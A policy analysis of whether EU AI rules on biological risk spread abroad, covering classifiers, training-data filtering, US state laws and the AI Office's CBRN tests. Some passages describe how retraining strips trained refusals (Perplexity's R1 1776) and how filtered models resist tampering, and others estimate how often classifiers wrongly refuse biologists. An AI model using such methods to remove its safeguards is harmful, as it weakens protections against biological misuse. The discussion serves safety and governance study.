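In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research institute GovAI. They tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's planned AI law would spread abroad, both through companies (the de facto effect) and through other governments. They thought the de facto effect especially likely for large American technology companies with products the law would class as "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants.

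Their main case remains untested because in 2026 EU legislators postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Their prediction about who would respond looks better, since most of the large American developers signed a European code, although it covers a class of model that the Commission's original proposal did not separately regulate.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the EU regime to be important as the first and most influential attempt to turn general ideas about trustworthy AI into specific requirements. For biological risk, however, the companies' own thresholds came first.

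The part of their report that has held up best refines Bradford's point about the cost of making a second version. That version is expensive when the rule affects an early stage of development, such as the choice of training data, because the company has to repeat every later stage, and cheaper when the rule affects something added at the end.

Anthropic's classifiers are an example of a safeguard added after a model is trained, and the extra computing they need has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an increase of about 1% for its successor. For a provider that spends $100 million a year on computing for users outside the EU, the early classifiers would add about $24 million a year and the later ones about $1 million. If a separate unfiltered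 service for those users cost $5 million a year to build, test and run, it would save money compared with the early classifiers but not the later ones.

A company may therefore keep a safeguard in every country, even if it could easily vary it by country, because the safeguard has become so inexpensive that removing it would save little. Anthropic has said that it was able to adopt its level 3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not be true of stricter ones. The incentive to treat countries differently could therefore return as models become more dangerous.

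### Safeguards inside the model

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the hardest safeguard to vary by country, because a provider that wanted a filtered model for Europe and an unfiltered one elsewhere would have to train the two models separately, at least from the point where their data differed.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological and other CBRN content from the training data of its gpt-oss models, which it released for download in August 2025. Everyone who downloads the models gets the result of that filtering, whether inside or outside the EU. This is good evidence that filtering training data affects users everywhere, but poor evidence that the Code caused the filtering, because OpenAI reused filters it had built for GPT-4o in 2024.

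Filtered models also resist tampering fairly well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with text related to biological threats removed, then tried to restore the knowledge by training them further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training and showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less well when a model can search the web.

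Trained refusals are part of the model too, but users can remove them more easily. The clearest example is R1, which DeepSeek trained to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and which still avoided them when people downloaded it elsewhere. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to remove this avoidance. A refusal to discuss a pathogen would spread with the model in the same way, and a skilled user could remove it by much the same method. A provider that runs its own service could also instruct one model to refuse more in some countries than in others, but there is no documented case of this for biology.

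Downloadable models have only these two kinds of safeguard. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported in October that Meta had published the weights of one model, the numbers needed to run it, but wanted to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. The Act exempts free and open models from some of the documentation duties. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models, so Meta would still have to assess the biological risk of such a model if it published the weights.

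### Filters, accounts and vetted access

Providers can easily vary filters on questions and answers by country, because the filters run alongside the model on the provider's own computers and the provider usually has a good idea of where a user is. OpenAI quickly made a country-specific change in March 2023, when it disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy after the country's data-protection authority objected. It restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls.

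There is no documented case of a provider running a biological filter in some countries and not in others. The documented differences are between models. Anthropic put its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but not on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

The uniformity is due partly to cost and partly to the nature of the harm, which can cross borders. An export version of a DVD does no damage in the country with stricter rules, but a pathogen released outside Europe could reach Europe within days, and an attacker inside Europe could disguise their location to use a less protected service. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards reduce the risk to society only if every relevant developer provides similar protection, and the same reasoning applies to countries.

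The Code may also limit how far signatories can weaken biological safeguards outside the EU. A signatory must find its systemic risks acceptable, and these include harm to public health in the EU. If it switched off its biological filters in Turkey or the United States, it would have to explain why an epidemic that began there would not count as such a risk. This argument is strong for infectious agents but weaker for chemical weapons, whose effects are mostly local. It depends on a reading of the Code that the AI Office may not share. Under that reading, signatories could not legally vary biological safeguards by country, even where doing so would be technically easy.

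Companies already apply account checks differently by country. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some business users to verify their organisation before using its most advanced models. The check requires an identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its service. It isn't specific to biology, but biologists who need those models have to pass it.

A company could adapt vetted access to a region more easily than any other safeguard, and OpenAI has done so in cybersecurity. Since May 2026, it has provided advanced models to European defenders through its EU Cyber Action Plan, working with EU and national agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI describes the plan as a way to reduce misuse while helping legitimate users. There is no documented equivalent for European biologists. If one appeared, two virologists asking the same question could get different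 answers because only one of them worked in the EU.

### Keeping a model out of Europe

A company can avoid the Code by not offering a model in the EU. Meta nearly did this with Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models released in September 2024. Its licence gave individuals living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that process images, though they could still use products that others had built with those versions. Meta used a similar exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from licences for some of its Hunyuan models.

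These licences show that a developer can choose to do without the EU market, at least for a model it gives away. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general, at a time when its main dispute with European regulators was over using personal data for training, so the licences don't show that concerns about biology played any part. A licence is also a weak barrier, since the files are the same everywhere and its terms are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

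Companies have more often delayed paid services in Europe than withheld them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with new biological safeguards in July 2025, users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. The company said only that it was still working on access for them. During those weeks, people elsewhere were using a product with strict biological safeguards that was unavailable there, close to the opposite of what the Brussels effect predicts.

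Muse Wonder may provide a better test, because a company that sells access to its model has more to lose by staying out of Europe than one that gives its model away. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta initially offered Muse Wonder to developers through its own service and planned to use it in the paid tier of its Muse agent.

### What legitimate biologists lose

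If companies apply the same safeguards everywhere, the safeguards' mistakes also affect users everywhere. The published measurements are reassuring on average but provide little evidence about the effect on biologists. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on a sample of ordinary conversations with Claude and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. According to Anthropic, the January 2026 version blocked about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

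Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so the average rate of wrongful refusals across all users can be low even if the few who do ask are often refused. If one conversation in 100 is about biology and every wrongful refusal occurs in those conversations, a rate of 0.38% across all traffic would mean 38% of biology conversations, and 0.05% would mean 5%. The real figures are probably lower, since some wrongful refusals will occur in conversations about other subjects. But neither measurement breaks the rate down by profession or country, so they can't rule out a serious problem for virologists.

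Anthropic has acknowledged that its classifiers flag some conversations by mistake. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that mistaken flags had fallen by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since May. It also let users continue an interrupted conversation with the older Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky. Switching models is a small inconvenience for a student checking a definition, but a researcher who needs the more capable model to analyse an unusual result may lose that help.

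Vetted access is supposed to solve this. Alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research, which offered a less restricted version of the model to vetted customers working in areas such as biodefence. OpenAI's description listed fields of work rather than countries. Anthropic also grants exemptions to trusted users. Both approaches favour researchers whose employers are easy for a company in San Francisco to check. A scientist at a large institute in Boston or Paris is likely to get access more easily than one at a small public-health laboratory that the company has never heard of, even if the second scientist needs it more urgently.

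The strictest national limits come from American companies' own policies, not the Code. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China or another unsupported country. A vaccine developer in Shanghai therefore can't use Claude even for harmless questions, though she can download a Chinese model from a company that hasn't signed the Code.

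### Bradford's five conditions

The size of the EU market is enough to keep companies that sell access there. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* says EU member states are among the company's top markets worldwide for subscribers, and few companies would give that up to avoid writing a safety report. Market size matters less to companies that give models away, as the Llama and Tencent licences show.

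The EU has had the legal authority to enforce its rules on AI models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). To regulate well, it also needs enough expertise to challenge a company's biological evidence. The AI Office had not shown that expertise by the time companies adopted their main safeguards, so fear of its inspectors can't explain why they adopted them.

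The Code's procedures require considerably more than the self-policing described in Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), but the Code is not strict about how much help with biology is too much. A company that follows its own threshold usually satisfies the Code already. Bradford's theory predicts that companies will converge on the strictest rule, which in biology has often been the company's own.

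Her fourth condition, an inelastic target, holds for chatbots and other paid services. But companies can refuse to serve European customers, and so far they have done this for some downloadable models and, temporarily, for some new products.

The theory depends most on non-divisibility, and whether that condition holds differs by safeguard. The effects of filtered training data and trained refusals are built into the model, so they apply wherever it is used. Biological filters, account checks and vetted access can all vary by country, and companies already vary the last two. The filters have stayed uniform because they cost little and because a pathogen can cross borders. Companies would have had both reasons without any European law.

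On the evidence to the end of 2026, the leading signatories give people outside Europe roughly the same biological safeguards as Europeans. The safeguards mostly spread from American companies to their users everywhere, including in Europe, and the EU then wrote the practice into its Code. This explains the similarity better than a strong de facto Brussels effect does. The Code has added reporting duties and wider coverage of risks, and it may yet prevent companies from weakening their safeguards. Its influence would be easier to establish if a signatory changed a biological threshold worldwide because the AI Office had objected to it.

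## 2025 and 2026: how other governments word the same risk

By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on advanced AI models that cover help with biological weapons, South Korea had a general AI law in force, and China had published a national framework on AI risks. If the de jure Brussels effect applies to biological risk, some of these texts should reuse the Code's wording or ideas. The three American laws contain nearly the same biological clause, but New York and Illinois took it from California, and most of it differs from the European clause.

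California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, dates from September 2025. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One way a model can do so is by providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The New York State Senate used the same definition in its amendments to the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats it with the same figures.

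| Text | Help covered | Threshold of harm | Who sets the capability line | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact | None | The provider, subject to the AI Office | August 2025, when the Act's duties began |
| California SB 53 | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer | 1 January 2026 |
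| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The developer | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | The developer | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Names no weapons; general duty to identify, assess and reduce risks | None | The government sets a computing threshold; the developer assesses the risks | 22 January 2026 |
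| China AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Knowledge and ability to make or use nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | None | Nobody; the framework is guidance | Published September 2025 |

South Korea's safety duty applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree. Since the Act names no weapons, the duty covers biological misuse only if a developer identifies it as a risk.

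China's framework, from a national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that terrorists and extremists could use AI to learn how to design, make and use such weapons. Its first version, from September 2024, recommended keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training sets. That restricts knowledge more directly than anything in the Code, which offers data filtering only as one possible safeguard, but the Chinese framework isn't legally binding.

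### Where California and the Code disagree

California's phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, while the Code's "significantly lowering the barriers" describes its effect on the person who receives it. Suppose a model coaches beginners about as well as a competent graduate student would, and this doubles their success at a difficult laboratory technique. A provider applying the Code would have good reason to call that significant, but a developer applying California's definition could argue that the model falls outside it because a graduate student isn't an expert.

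California's clause also requires a weapon, so it leaves out the laboratory accidents that the Code covers. The definition has a threshold of harm too, so an attack that could injure at most 40 people and cause $200 million in damage would not be a catastrophic risk in California, however much the model contributed. The Code has no such threshold, although a provider would still have to consider whether harm of that size was systemic.

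California's definition is more precise about published information than export controls are. It excludes a risk from information that is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" outside foundation models, the broad class of models that includes chatbots. Export controls leave open whether a tailored answer made of published pieces is exempt, but under California's wording such an answer often appears not to be. A protocol copied from a journal article would qualify for the exclusion, but advice on why one user's experiment failed probably wouldn't, because it is unlikely to exist in a similar form elsewhere.

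The exclusion also sets part of the baseline that a model is compared with. Another chatbot doesn't count as a public source, so a developer can't argue that its model's answers are harmless because rival models already give them. The Code doesn't rule out that argument. Two developers in California could still disagree about what an expert is, and each sets its own capability thresholds.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no equivalent to Measure 4.2 of the Code, which forbids signatories to release a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. SB 53 also covers fewer models, because its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The largest ESM3 protein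 model used about a ninetieth of the computing in California's threshold.

### Evidence of borrowing

Several of these texts are too early to have copied the final Code. China published its first framework two months before the Code's first draft. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. California's definition also draws on SB 1047, an earlier state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill covered CBRN weapons that caused mass casualties and already exempted public information.

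The dates of SB 53 itself are less conclusive. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded it into a transparency law in the same week of July 2025 that the European Commission published the final Code, but the third draft had been public since March, so California legislators could have read it. Illinois legislators had even more opportunity to read the Code, because they finished their law a year after it appeared.

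The wording gives little sign that anyone used that opportunity. The American definition does not contain "barriers to entry", "malicious actors", "accidents" or "related weapons or materials". Apart from the four kinds of weapon, the main shared word is "release". The Code's chairs added it in July 2025, but it is too ordinary to prove anything.

The Illinois law borrows from California's, with the same biological clause, figures for deaths and damage, and exemption for public information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing a core regulatory template. New York changed its wording to match California's. The original RAISE Act referred to "critical harm" and counted 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that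 the amended law uses California's term and definition. Another law-firm summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, notes that New York and California now use the same thresholds to decide which developers they cover.

Legislators and officials also name American sources. In SB 53's findings, California legislators credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts convened by the governor, and note that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The findings don't mention the EU. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise traces key elements of the law to the group's report. Governor Kathy Hochul said the amendments to New York's law were meant to bring it closer to California's, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Morrison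 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the California and New York laws as the main models for Illinois's. American politicians have little to gain from crediting Brussels, so their silence about the EU is only weak evidence against its influence, but their explicit references to other sources are stronger evidence.

Recognizing EU compliance would be a more practical form of influence, because a company could then do its safety paperwork once. California can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision, which also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. Neither provision covers foreign law, so a company that has sent a full Model Report to the AI Office must still meet California's requirements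 separately, though it can reuse much of the material.

European standards could still enter California's system in a smaller way. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practices, and the developer could cite the Code there. The state's Department of Technology must also consider international standards when it reviews the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, which it must do each year starting by 1 January 2027. That review doesn't extend to what counts as help with a weapon.

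Other governments had a stronger reason to copy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, than they have to copy the Code's biological clause. As Crum notes, countries were keen to meet the GDPR's standards so that personal data could keep flowing to and from Europe, and it inspired laws in California in 2018 and Brazil in 2020. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit to a country that adopts the clause, because that country's developers would still have to satisfy the AI Office themselves.

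### Shared sources

A common origin explains the similarities between these texts better than European influence does. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. China's 2024 framework described almost the same risk, with its elements in almost the same order. The EU took its phrase about barriers to entry from the G7, which had taken it from the companies' White House commitments. When the Code's chairs started writing, the US and Chinese governments and the leading companies were already describing the danger in similar terms.

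Some people worked on both documents, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright and a lead writer of the California expert report. He didn't lead the European group that drafted the biological clause, so this overlap doesn't show that the clause went from Europe to California. But the two processes drew on one fairly small community, in which ideas could pass in either direction without this being visible in the final wording.

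The EU might have helped in a way that wouldn't show up in a comparison of texts. In Bradford's theory, companies that have already paid to comply with European rules have less reason to oppose similar rules at home. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code and endorsed SB 53 that September, which is consistent with the theory. But in August 2024, before the Code's first draft, it had written that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, so its willingness to accept regulation in California doesn't depend on the Code.

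The pattern among the American states is closer to the "California effect", political scientist David Vogel's 1990s term for the spread of California's stricter standards, such as those for car emissions. Crum's experimentalist theory also describes part of it well. Illinois copied the definition, then added mandatory independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. One would expect such changes from a legislature that was watching its neighbours and trying to improve on their laws.

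### The law at home

California's law may also matter more to the companies than Europe's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in the state. Meta could refuse to sign the Code or withhold a model from Europe, but it can't avoid SB 53 in the same way if it trains a model above the computing threshold.

OpenAI's documents contain the clearest sign of California's influence on a definition. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A year later, its summary for the EU and California used California's much lower figures to define systemic risk. The Code has no such figures, so OpenAI appears to have used an American state's to explain how it complies with European law. It didn't change its biological capability tiers to match, so the new figures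 may affect what it has to report more than what its models will answer.

The EU can impose larger fines than California. It can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. A developer that wanted to avoid fines would focus more on the EU's rules, even if it used California's definition of catastrophe.

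### A British proposal to take the decision from companies

The United Kingdom has no law on the safety of advanced AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests them, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee bases its concern partly on comments by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

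The committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. This departs from the Code more than any difference in wording does. In Europe and in all three American states, developers first set their own capability limits, and regulators check their work or make them publish it. A British government that followed the committee's reasoning would itself have to decide how much help with biology an AI model may give.

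The government doesn't have to accept the report, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has taken up some of its themes. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), published a transcript of the prime minister's evidence to MPs on 30 November. Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". None of them defines a harm or sets a threshold. His remark most relevant to biology was that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors and keep them from bad ones, which would bring back the old test of purpose.

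Burnham offered the principles as a start on "global guardrails", which he wants to pursue when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A British-led agreement might therefore define unacceptable biological risk, but it would not have to start from the Code's definition.

### Washington's opposition and the Commission's hopes

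The American government has been the main political obstacle to the spread of European rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called the Trump administration a staunch opponent of the EU's approach. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation and called for an international regime that "fosters AI technology rather than strangles it". After the EU–US trade deal that summer, the US commerce secretary left open further talks about what he regarded as an attack on American technology companies.

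The administration has also opposed state regulation of AI. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to work towards a national AI policy and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned that federal proposals could displace state AI laws quickly, while the federal rules would depend on testing methods and certified assessors that didn't yet exist. This could leave a period with no state law in force and nothing to replace it.

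Such a gap would increase European influence. American developers would no longer be bound by the Californian definition but would still have to comply with the AI Act to sell in the EU. The Act would then be the main binding law on biological misuse for most of them, even though no American legislature had adopted any of the Code's wording. A federal law with its own biological clause would reduce European influence and give other countries a second template to copy.

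The Commission still wants an international agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that the Commission has renewed its efforts since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

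These forums are more likely to produce a shared description of the danger than to adopt the Code's clause. All EU member states and China supported the Paris summit statement, but it didn't mention the AI Act, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Chatham House suggested that the AI Office share lessons from drafting the Code with other countries' safety institutes and with the OECD, which runs a voluntary reporting scheme under the Hiroshima Process. That would spread European experience of writing and checking safety frameworks, but it would do less to spread the Code's wording on biological risk.

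## 2026: the AI Office's own biological tests and first use of its powers

In February 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, announced that the AI Office had chosen it to lead three years of work on CBRN risks from AI models. The Code lets each provider decide what "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" means, but the AI Office needs its own interpretation before it can tell a provider that theirs is wrong. The contract pays for scenarios of how harm could happen, thresholds and tests. If the AI Office uses them to judge models, the clause could gain a fairly fixed meaning with no change to its wording.

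### The contract

The work is Lot 1 of tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9,080,000 in six lots, five of them about specific systemic risks. The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million according to *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a procurement adviser's post urging safety researchers to bid, though the price in the signed contract may differ. Roughly €600,000 a year, shared among several organisations and covering four kinds of weapon, would pay for many computer-based tests but probably few laboratory trials.

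FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners: SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threat expertise, and Equistamp for building evaluations.

Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors will begin with workshops. They and the AI Office will produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds", which will guide the choice of tests. The contractors will adapt some existing public tests and write new ones that are private to the Commission. They must also produce a reference procedure and a reporting template, carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request, and brief the Commission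 regularly on new models and incidents.

Under the Code, a provider chooses its own scenarios, tiers and tests, and the contract gives the AI Office its own version of all three. The tender does not require providers to adopt that version, but a provider whose test results were much more reassuring than the AI Office's would have to explain the difference.

The reporting template could be useful even before the thresholds exist. In the invented example, Companies A and B got the same trial result, but Company A could release its model while Company B had to add safeguards, because they had defined their tiers differently. If a template required both companies to report the task, the baseline and the success rate of each group, the AI Office would see that their results were the same and could ask Company A why it needed less protection. The Office would still need a threshold to decide which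 company was right.

Developers can't train their models on private test questions, and secrecy also protects detailed questions about weapons that might be useful to an attacker. But private tests reduce legal certainty, which was one of the reasons for signing the Code, because providers can't check their models against them before release. Outside biologists also can't point out questions that treat ordinary research as dangerous. If the AI Office comes to rely on these tests, they could become the EU's most exact account of hazardous biology, though almost nobody would be allowed to read them.

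### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the public tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio (2026) plans to bring into the Commission's assessment framework. SecureBio will also write new tests for scenarios that existing ones miss, compare models' performance with human experts', and build the software to run the tests consistently.

The test poses practical problems from virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Much of what it covers is knowledge that people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. Many questions include an image, such as one of cells under a microscope. A test-taker gets credit for a question only by selecting every true statement from a list and no false ones.

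The test had 322 questions when SecureBio and its collaborators introduced it in April 2025. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a new model already on public sale, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

The test has since changed slightly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a model called Beam, says the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, and on those they place it among the highest-performing models. A score on the text questions can't be compared with o3's 43.8%, which came from a larger test with images. Regulators will have difficulty comparing models if companies report results on "the Virology Capabilities Test" after using different questions.

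Even on identical questions, a high score shows that a model knows what a virologist would do next, but not that a beginner could follow its advice. Such a model may help a trained person far more than a beginner. In the laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, the best direct evidence from that year, models of o3's generation gave beginners no clear advantage. If the AI Office had treated a score above the expert average as proof that a model significantly lowers the barriers for beginners, that trial would not have supported it.

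The virologists in the comparison also worked without AI, so their scores show how a model compares with an expert. But the "potential impact" half of the Code's clause is about what an expert can do with a model's help. Measuring that would require an uplift study with experts, which the tender allows the AI Office to order.

The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material, which makes the test safer to circulate, but anyone interpreting the results has to infer a dangerous ability from a harmless one. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper proposing a benchmark for refusals, argues that most existing benchmarks don't separate catastrophic risks from dual-use research or from benign knowledge. The AI Office can't determine from a single percentage which answers a provider should withhold, because a vaccine laboratory would want most of the help that earns a high score on this test.

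*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a risk tier should depend on how easily people can access a system and how serious the consequences would be, as well as on the system's capability. It rates protein design as a moderate risk in isolation and a higher one when the user can also order synthesised DNA, works in a laboratory, or lets the system run experiments by itself. On this view, a threshold expressed as a test score would have to vary with how a provider releases its model.

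Writing a test, however, requires choices that the Code's drafters avoided. Appendix 1.4 names no organism. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. If the Commission's private tests work similarly, their questions will bring a list of agents back into European AI policy without the public consultation that the Code went through.

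### The same specialists in Brussels and Washington

SecureBio describes the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations. The first came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing advanced models. Although the two governments openly disagree about regulating AI, both have hired this small organisation to help measure one of AI's most serious risks.

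This could make European and American practice converge by a route that Bradford's theory doesn't cover. Officials on both sides would be looking at similar results because the same specialists had written the questions and recruited the experts for comparison. This wouldn't require a company to extend a European rule to its American users or a legislature to copy a clause.

Washington and Brussels so far share expertise in measurement, but not a common standard. Washington could decide that a score calls for no action even if Brussels responds to the same score by seeking stronger filters. SecureBio's contracts give it no power to make either decision. But a threshold is easiest to set at a point that a test can detect, so the people who design the tests will influence where both governments can set theirs. They will also pass on their blind spots. If their scenarios gave too little weight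 to accidents, for example, both regulators could miss the same danger and each be reassured by the other's agreement.

### GovAI's recommendations

The consortium has until about the start of 2029, and models are changing much faster than that schedule. GovAI's report of 19 October 2026, by Bhuvana Sudarshan, Zaheed Kara, Matthew van der Merwe, John Halstead and others, focuses on what providers and the AI Office could do under the existing Code.

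GovAI identifies three problems. Biological evaluations are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Providers have concentrated on testing their standard public releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes. The AI Office can also see little of how a provider monitors, escalates and responds to a new biological finding.

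The report makes nine recommendations in five priority areas:

- evaluating the biological risks of trusted-access versions of a model
- setting up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release
- reporting how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting biological uplift in a standard format

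The standard format for uplift would do the most to give the Code's clause a common meaning, for the reason Companies A and B illustrate. Named responses would help with a different problem, which is that two providers can currently agree that a model has reached a dangerous level and still respond differently, one by restricting answers and the other by checking who is asking. If each provider had to state in advance which safeguards a threshold triggers, the AI Office could hold it to that statement.

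Trusted access is the hardest of the five to get right. Providers offer biologists a less restricted model because the ordinary filters hinder their work, and heavy testing requirements could discourage providers from doing so. But biologists are also the users most able to increase the harm of an attack, and the version they receive may differ greatly from the one the provider tested. Requiring the provider to evaluate that version seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't have to repeat all the tests for every new customer.

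GovAI presents its proposals as ways to meet requirements that the Code already states in general terms, though it says that some depend on new guidance or a revised Code. The proposals could also affect companies that haven't signed the Code, because the Commission draws on it when assessing those that comply by other means. The AI Office might therefore expect Meta, which refused to sign, to report its uplift results in the same format. GovAI has an interest in the proposals, since it is a subcontractor on the CBRN contract and the consortium has promised to help standardise reporting. Its diagnosis could still be right, and the first problem it identifies is obvious to anyone who tries to compare the tiers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published.

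### Forecasting the next tier

The Code requires each provider to estimate when it will reach its next tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other providers. The signatories took up joint forecasting at a meeting in March 2026.

For the leading companies, the next tier in biology mostly concerns experts and new weapons. *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had protections because it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known weapons, but that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel ones. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5 "high" for biology and chemistry. With a forecast, the AI Office would know roughly how long it has before it needs tests of how much models help experts, which take longer to prepare than a set of questions.

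A pooled forecast is meaningful only if the companies predict the same event, such as a model reaching a stated score on a shared test or producing a stated uplift in a trial of a given design. If one company expects to pass its next biological tier in 2027 and another expects to pass its own in 2029, they may disagree about how fast models are improving, or they may agree about that and define their tiers differently. An average of 2028 would describe neither company's expectation. The forecasting duty therefore gives companies a reason to agree on common measures, even though the final Code dropped the requirement for comparable tiers.

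Companies could agree on an event to forecast without committing to treat it as dangerous. The AI Office could later adopt that event as a threshold, and the companies would find it awkward to object that nobody could measure it.

### What the AI Office can do with a test result

The tender refers to the articles of the AI Act under which evidence can lead to legal pressure. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

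| Provision | Power | Possible use in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information from a provider | Ask for the full results behind a biological tier |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and help from independent experts | Run the Commission's private tests |
| Article 93 | Request compliance or mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Ask for stronger filters or tighter access |
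| Article 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Penalise misleading answers or a refusal to give access |

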